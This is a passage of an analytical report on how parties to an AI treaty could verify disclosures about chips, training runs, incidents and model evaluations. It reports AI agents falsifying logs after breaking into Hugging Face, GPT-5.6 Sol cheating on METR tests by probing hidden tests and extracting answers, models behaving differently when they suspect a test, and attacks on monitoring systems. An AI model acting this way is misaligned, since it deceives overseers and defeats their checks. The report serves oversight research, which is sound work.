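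A treaty can require parties to report the results of tests they have run, or require them to run particular tests. A duty only to report gives developers a reason not to test. If parties must report every result that bears on biological weapons, for example, a laboratory can comply without disclosing anything by never testing for this, whereas careful testing could oblige it to disclose alarming findings. However, a reporting duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the treaty was signed, and an unreported result in a laboratory's files is fairly clear evidence of an omission.

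A duty to run specified tests removes the incentive to stay ignorant. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test how far a frontier model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results were bad enough, the developer would have to reduce the risk and retest before deploying the model widely. B could easily see if a required result was missing, and could compare A's results with its own.

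If an agreement lists the tests that must be run, parties need to look only for the dangers on that list. A developer could also run the right test badly, so the rule would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the stage of training, and the list would need frequent revision. It seems best to require developers both to run the listed tests and to report any other result above an agreed level of severity. They would then have to do some testing, though they could still avoid learning about unlisted dangers.

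The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have public institutes, rather than developers, do much of the testing. The institutes would examine models during development, with access to at least some of their inner workings, and governments would have to pause a project if an institute found the risk unacceptable. Developers might also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The sensitive information would go to a public body, usually one in the developer's own country.

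This arrangement protects secrecy better than the MIRI draft but provides less assurance. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get such deep access only to models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. B would then rely on A's institute to report honestly about A's laboratories. Britain and the United States have tested models jointly and could probably accept this, but the United States and China would face much the same problem of trust that the treaty was supposed to solve.

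### Incidents

Incidents can't be scheduled, so the duty to report one has to be triggered by an event. The MIRI draft contains only a few such duties. A party that discovers an oversized training run must report it, and each party must set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental restricted discoveries. Neither duty has a deadline in hours or days. Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm caused by AI and would let citizens report it too, partly because evidence of real harm might build support for a treaty. They do not set a minimum level of harm for reporting.

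Three experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas about what the United States and China should report through their planned channel. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a report is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

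These thresholds would lead to different results. If an American agent got into a Shanghai hospital's records, copied a few and left everything running, Triolo's trigger would require a report. Chan's probably would not, since the harm is small. Sisson would presumably class it as an accident, but her categories do not specify how serious an accident must be before one government tells the other.

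If a model in an American laboratory tried to escape its test environment and failed, only Sisson's first category would cover the attempt, because the model would have reached no outside system and harmed nobody. China would probably learn more about the danger from the failed attempt than from the hospital intrusion, and the laboratory would be more reluctant to report it.

Triolo's threshold is the easiest to apply, because investigators can usually establish whether an agent had permission to enter a system, but it could produce many reports. Chan's threshold would produce fewer, but somebody must assess the damage first, and an attack may spread in the meantime. The governments could use both, with an immediate call for serious harm and a periodic list of lesser intrusions.

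An incident report could be short, because the other side mainly needs to know what happened, when, which systems the agent reached and whether anyone has stopped it. Even a short report may reveal that an unreleased model exists and which safeguards failed, and a rival could exploit the weakness before the developer fixed it.

The first report will often be wrong, even from an honest party. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a developer relying on those logs might have sincerely reported a much smaller incident. An agreement that requires a party to report quickly should therefore also require it to correct the report later, and should not treat every correction as an admission of breach. The deadline should run from when the party learned of the incident or reasonably should have, because otherwise a laboratory could extend its deadline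 by not checking its logs.

Deliberate attacks, Sisson's second category, are harder to cover with a disclosure duty because a government that ordered an attack will not report it. Most reports would be about criminals and other private attackers.

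## Checking declarations of chips and training runs

When State A files its register, State B needs to find out whether the listed clusters match their entries and do only the work A has declared, and whether A has clusters it never listed. B can take measurements at a listed cluster, but it needs different and mostly less reliable methods to find an unlisted one.

Baker and colleagues divide the task further. At a listed cluster, B must check that A did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, and that the chips did no other large job. B must also check that A has no hidden clusters large enough to matter. Checking whether the work followed the rules may involve testing the model itself, which raises separate problems.

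### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four checks, so one layer would be enough if it worked perfectly, and the others would be backups.

| Layer | What B gets from it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Existing chips are probably not secure enough |
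| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of how much computing took place | The estimate is imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from A's own staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Slips and inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
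| National intelligence | Evidence that A did not choose to share | Third parties cannot easily check it |

The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Power meters can't detect a cluster in an unmetered building, so Baker and colleagues complete the sensor layer by tracking chips from the factory. The on-chip layer also needs someone to find the older chips that lack the right features. The three layers that rely on people make the technical ones harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or meters takes staff, any of whom might disclose it.

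Scher and Thiergart cover many of the same methods but arrange them by purpose: locating chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a model's test results are genuine. They also estimate how many years each method needs. They assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want verification to make a forbidden run take, for example, more than 100 times as long.

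The two papers differ most over access. Scher and Thiergart think that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues treat cameras and searches for hidden clusters as supplements, because a determined state could evade them, and put more weight on devices that check A's work without exposing it. Two rivals that needed to begin verification quickly would probably have to start with inspectors, even if they disliked letting them in.

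### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visiting to count A's chips check the identity of a random sample. The parties would then install cameras and jointly monitor the exits so that nobody could carry chips out between visits. Inspectors can also fit seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. The START treaty had rules for this kind of continuous monitoring.

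A serial number may only be a sticker, however. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper proposes that inspectors confirm who their guides are, examine the labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works. A more thorough check uses a secret cryptographic key inside each advanced chip that a working chip can use to prove its identity.

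Inspectors will rarely have time to do this for every machine. Suppose A's register lists 1,000 server racks and 10 of the entries are false. If B inspects n of the N racks at random, each false entry has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping inspection. The chance that all d false entries escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. B decides what chance b of missing them all it can accept, and solves for n. The result is a standard formula in nuclear safeguards:

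n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

With N = 1,000, d = 10 and b = 0.1, the term b^(1/d) is 0.794, so B must inspect about 206 racks. B then has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and one is enough to show that the register is wrong.

The number of racks B must inspect depends heavily on how many entries are false. B would need to inspect 900 racks to have the same chance of finding a single false one, but only 23 to find at least one if 100 were false. B must therefore decide in advance how many false racks would worry it. If each rack holds 32 H100s, ten racks would take about a year to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which A must report a run, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. B might accept a 10% chance of missing all ten in one inspection, because it can inspect again. If A leaves the same racks in place and B draws a fresh sample every quarter, the chance of missing all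 ten in all four of a year's inspections is about one in 10,000.

The formula is correct only if inspectors recognise every false rack they look at. If they recognise only half of them, B needs to inspect about 411 racks for the same assurance, so training the inspectors may be cheaper than sending more of them.

Avellar and Grunewald describe cheaper checks, designed for American export controls. An auditor can direct a staff member around the building over live video, giving unpredictable instructions so that a faked video is harder to prepare. Officials can also pick a chip by serial number and require the owner to send it to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This should disrupt the owner's work very little, since the operators of one fleet of 1,056 GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI) were already replacing about 0.45% a year because of faults. But A might hesitate to send its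 chips to a rival's embassy, so the method probably suits exporters and their customers better than it suits A and B.

The chip can also help verify its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Developers have tested a rudimentary version on the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. But timing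 replies cannot locate a chip in a crate, and a capable state might be able to distort the measurements.

### Checking what the chips have done

Party A keeps a log of the jobs run on a listed cluster to show that they left no time for a forbidden training run. Party B verifies as much of the log as it needs.

How much B has to verify depends on the size of that run. With the same assumptions about speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so B must account for about 87% of them. At a site with 100,000, B must account for almost 99%. If A can spread one run over all its million chips, B must account for all but 0.13% of their time.

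That standard is demanding because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and 2.8 million chip-hours is only about 1,300 chips for 90 days. They warn that sensors and taps outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. A and B would have to raise their reporting threshold, find more precise methods, or limit how easily A's sites can work together.

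**Re-running a sample.** To check that the log is true, B can have a small part of the declared work repeated. A submits its code, data and intermediate results to a secure data centre. B chooses segments of the training run at random, and the centre's operators repeat them to see whether the results roughly match those A declared. Ideally, B learns only whether they match. Both sides would have to trust the data centre with some of A's most valuable secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that A might submit results it never computed, so B would need further tests to detect forgeries.

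An honest training run may also fail to match exactly when repeated. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and according to *Hawkeye* (2026), small differences between systems can accumulate until a repeated run produces a different model. If B allows for such differences, A could hide some other work within that allowance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduced the results of inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, bit for bit with two widely used, unmodified software packages, provided that the verifier knew certain key settings. This makes a strict comparison possible for inference, but B is mainly worried about training.

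**Power meters and other sensors.** Re-running can confirm the jobs in A's log but can't reveal a job that A left out. To detect omitted jobs, Baker and colleagues would attach sensors to the hardware and check whether the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use is wrong for those jobs. A sensor on every chip would be more precise than one on every rack, but the parties would have to make and install millions of sensors.

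In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported supply-current measurements from an Nvidia H200. The recordings covered training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and included episodes of training hidden in what the operator had declared as inference. Hidden training is the right case to study, though a data centre with 100,000 chips would be much harder to measure than a laboratory setup.

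Scher and Thiergart doubt that B could tell training from inference by power use alone if A tried to disguise the training. They suggest giving an inspector temporary access to A's code. The inspector would confirm that a job was allowed and record its power pattern, which B could then compare with later readings. A would have to expose its code again whenever it changed the job.

A **network tap** copies or samples data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues would ideally place taps between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world.

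The device would compute a hash of all this traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. B would receive the hashes while A kept the data, and optical splitters would let A confirm that nothing else was reaching B. B could later choose some of the hashes and require A to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give B a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there were. A could still run a secret job inside the building but would struggle to send the results out through the tapped cables. The parties would need guards or cameras to stop someone carrying the results out.

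**Slower connections.** Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the updates needed for a large training run. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. However, the slow connections would also obstruct permitted services that handle images or video, and developers may find ways to train with less communication.

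The pods would work better for A and B than under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A pod of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only three months to reach 10^24, where the draft's ban begins.

**Features inside the chips.** A chip with secure boot is meant to run only approved system software. This software could record every job and sign the record with the chip's secret key, which would give B more detailed evidence than any outside sensor. But such security features have often proved vulnerable. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own versions and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to seal a small secure processor in a tamper-proof box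 with the existing chip. The processor is simpler than an AI chip, so the parties could examine it more thoroughly before trusting it.

### Finding what A left out

B draws its sample from the register, so sampling can't find a site that isn't on it. B could inspect all 1,000 racks, find every entry correct, and still not know whether a warehouse in the next town holds undeclared chips. The formula's 90% applies only to false entries in the register.

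B can instead track the chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could record each new chip and check that it reached a registered site.

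B can learn from supply records that chips are missing before it knows where they are. If the records show that 1.1 million H100-equivalents entered A's territory and A has registered one million, A has to account for the other 100,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes work by a researcher named Ramli that uses existing customs data to identify the countries through which smuggled chips may pass. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking worked for all new chips, B would need to search only for the chips A already had when the agreement began.

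That stock is still a serious problem. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment of a large data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which an image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Electricity records have a similar limit, and getting them usually requires help from A's utilities. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a data centre, a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that A could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it actively tried, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

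People may know about a site that satellites miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, without counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person, so that they could report a false declaration without first having to approach a foreign government in secret. The programme could also offer anonymity and rewards. In interviews, verifiers would keep to an agreed list of questions, partly to protect trade secrets, and compare the answers. A could respond by using a small, closely watched team, which will become easier as AI does more of the engineering.

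Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without A's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But B may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained such evidence, which makes it harder for others to judge.

Good checks at declared clusters would also make a hidden site less useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that violators might do forbidden research at a small secret site, then train on large monitored clusters because they need the computing power. B might miss the research but notice an unapproved method when A tried to train with it. These checks would not help if the hidden site were large enough for the training too.

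### What is ready

Most of the estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart, who published them in November 2024.

| Method | Main use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, inspections and counts | Locating declared chips | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Jointly monitored exits | Keeping chips at declared sites | Under two years |
| Timing replies from chips | Locating declared chips | Two to four years; Avellar and Grunewald expect about one |
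| Tamper-evident seals and similar measures | Detecting interference | One to five years |
| Secure processor boxed with an existing chip | Locating chips and checking their use | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and fit |
| New chips with stronger security | Locating chips and checking their use | At least two years to develop, then more than a year to replace much of the stock |
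| Slower connections between pods | Preventing large training runs | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running samples | Confirming declared work | Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems; exact matching has worked for inference |
| Power and other sensors | Finding undeclared work | Unsolved problems; laboratory measurements in 2026 |
| Taps on outside links | Finding undeclared work | A design; Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months |
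| Satellite images | Finding large hidden sites | Under a year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All of the checks | Possible at short notice, according to Baker and colleagues |

The disagreement over timing replies is partly about who might cheat. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and a method can do that even if some smugglers evade it. Scher and Thiergart want a method that works even against the most capable governments with physical access to the chips. A location check could therefore be good enough for checking Nvidia's customers next year but not for checking A and B.

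Some of the shorter periods that Scher and Thiergart estimated have now passed, but their estimates assumed serious political support and an early start to the work, and neither seems to have happened. The technical work of 2026 is mainly prototypes, designs and laboratory tests, and no state seems to have made a determined attempt to defeat any of it.

If A and B signed their treaty tomorrow, B would have to rely mostly on inspectors at the listed sites, staff willing to talk, and its own intelligence agencies. If B could not check what some chips were doing, it could ask A to slow their connections, or to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Switching them off needs almost no new technology, but it could cost A a great deal of income, so A would have a good reason to help develop the alternatives.

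## Checking what a party says about capabilities and safeguards

Somebody has to test A's models to find out what they can do, because B could not learn this even from a complete count of A's chips and computing hours. A model that breaks into a practice computer network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have had testers who gave it poor tools or too little time. Righetti's argument that a model that fails is probably safe therefore holds only if the testers tried hard.

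One successful attack proves that a safeguard, such as a filter or monitoring system, has a vulnerability, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. In October 2026 two researchers, one of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finished a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its own models for misbehaviour. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, and a similar exercise at Anthropic in March had found several. If such vulnerabilities are normal, a party that promised safeguards without any would probably be in breach as soon as it signed.

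### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. OpenAI advises evaluators that a standard harness suits comparisons of systems under identical conditions but can understate a model's ability if it lacks features that would help. It gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose results on networks built for hacking practice changed materially with the harness.

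The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. A declaration that the model can't do the task would therefore seem reasonable to someone who tested it once and false to someone who tested it fifty times. The fifty-attempt figure matters more to an attacker who can try that many times.

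### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR set out to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. Length is measured by the time a human would need, so the figure does not describe how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

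The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

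| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Failing a model that steals the answer seems fair because it has not done the task, but it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the theft as a success overstates how well the model would do where there is no answer to steal, though finding the hole takes skill, and B might worry about that skill. Discarding the attempts avoids the argument but loses data. It left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

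METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. B would be less comfortable relying on such scores if they came from A.

Suppose the treaty between A and B required each to report any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. A model with these results would be above that threshold under two of the three scoring methods, but not under METR's standard method. A could cite the standard method and not report the model, while B could cite either of the others and accuse A of failing to report it.

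Even if the parties agreed on the scoring rule, the treaty would still have to specify which number counts, because 24 hours lies inside both of the intervals in the table. Whether cheating attempts were counted as failures or discarded, A would have nothing to report if the treaty used the low end of the interval and would have to report if it used the high end.

The standard method counts every cheating attempt as a failure, so a developer that doesn't correct its model's cheating might keep the measured horizon below a treaty's threshold. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so A might be able to change its score without changing the model.

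### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a chip being counted by an inspector, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid "covert actions" such as lying or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

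However, the models often speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed those thoughts and fell when they added such thoughts. The training may therefore have partly taught the models to behave well when they suspected a test. OpenAI acknowledges that this could have distorted the results.

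A model that notices it is being tested may look worse than it is, so B cannot assume that it will look better. OpenAI researchers describe how a model could recognise an alignment test but misjudge what the testers want, for example by obeying dangerous instructions that it should refuse. In some scenarios, the models reasoned about the test so elaborately that the researchers found it difficult to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

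Evaluators sometimes decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. One reason Apollo gave was the model's strong awareness of being tested, according to a forum post by Ivanov that cites the model's system card (the safety document published with it). Apollo also had little time, having received its first version of the model on 24 January, 12 days before the release.

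The treaty might require party A to submit an outside assessment before releasing a model, and an honest assessor might decline to give one. It seems wrong to call this a breach, because A would not have hidden anything. But if A could then release the model as though it had passed, A would gain from building models that nobody can assess. A better rule would require the same precautions after an inconclusive test as after a bad one.

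Good results can be ambiguous too. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. An agreement that penalised A for every bad finding would give A a reason to train away the visible signs of a problem without fixing it.

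### What a party can fairly promise

A can promise to run a named test in a specified way and to keep everything the test produced, but for these reasons it can't sensibly promise that its declaration states a model's "true" capability. The agreement would have to fix the computing budget and the scoring rule, as well as the tools, the number of attempts and the stage of training. For safeguards, OpenAI advises recording the configuration tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed.

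The test records matter more than the score. If A kept the full transcripts of a test like METR's, B could apply all three scoring rules itself, and any dispute would be over which rule to use rather than what happened. A would be in breach if it tested a weaker version of the model, left out some of the attempts or destroyed the transcripts, and B could prove any of these without establishing how capable the model is. A would not be in breach merely because the model later turned out to be better than its score.

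The transcripts need protection from A's staff, and perhaps from AI systems too. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record such misbehaviour as critical to security.

The main objection to naming a test in the treaty is that the test will go out of date. A developer can also train its models to do well or badly on it. METR said in a job notice that its time-horizon test is close to saturation, meaning that the tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models, and that it expects a successor to be running within 6 to 18 months. A treaty that named the 2026 version could soon rely on a test that measures very little. The parties would need a technical body that could replace the test without renegotiating the treaty. They could also require a party to report any evidence it already has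 that the test understates a model's capabilities.

### Embedded evaluators

Even with a complete set of transcripts, B would not know what A had chosen not to test, or whether A had trained the model on the test. METR thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing access to a laboratory's models, records and staff, is meant to have that depth of access.

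Outside testers have usually had limited control over what is published about their findings. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into its system cards. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

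In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee-like access". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

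### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to the outside assessments it had promised in the White House Accord. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
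|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
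| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", with little further detail | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it is assessing. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

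Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, or would put security at risk or expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. The same principle applies when OpenAI redacts confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redaction affects what readers can judge.

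Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than silence, although readers might never learn what the engineer said.

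OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This arrangement would be of little use to an employee who wanted to report a false declaration in confidence.

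### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement on 15 October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as exclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, and will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it.

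METR may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

These terms are broader than any OpenAI gave, but only METR has them. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A laboratory could therefore advertise its most open arrangement while most of its evaluators worked under stricter terms.

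### Are the evaluators independent, safe and numerous enough?

The argument for embedding evaluators is that they can follow up on what they find, and so will notice things that a finished report leaves out. Several of OpenAI's critics accept that the November assessments are worthwhile. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator serving an AI agreement would need to check this.

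Much of the criticism is that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

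An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though developers let it use their models for free. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. It is less clear who pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, though OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power.

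Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. Another of its chosen evaluators, Faculty, might not meet that standard. Accenture owns Faculty, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards.

Unpaid evaluators can still come under pressure, because the laboratory decides whom to invite back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. An agreement could solve much of this problem by having a joint body choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a more limited proposal, that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and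 access.

Security is a fair reason for some of the restrictions. An evaluator who works at two laboratories could carry methods from one to the other, and outsiders give thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two laboratories at once. An observer from management would probably discourage staff from speaking freely, and exclusive contracts would quickly use up the few qualified teams. Anthropic instead keeps the work of the METR team evaluating it from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. A and B would need stronger barriers, since each would suspect an evaluator of working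 for the other's intelligence service.

**Scope** may be the hardest problem to solve with better contract terms. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams backed by decades of established procedure.

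The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More evaluators would help, but when evaluators find nothing, B should not treat that as evidence about records that nobody had time to read.

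A binding agreement could make providing access a duty, so that refusing it would be a breach. B could show fairly easily that A had refused to hand over a listed record or had barred an evaluator from a meeting, but it might never prove that A had understated a model's ability. Exceptions like OpenAI's would weaken this duty if A could decide when they applied. Someone outside A would have to be able to look at the withheld material, if only to confirm that it was what A claimed.

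## When incomplete disclosure is a material breach in law

Suppose B has proved that A left a cluster off its register. A has broken the treaty, and B can demand a correction. But B must keep its own promises unless it has a legal ground for stopping, usually a material breach by A. No tribunal seems to have applied this rule to an AI agreement, and the two leading cases concern a colonial territory and a dam.

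### The treaty rule

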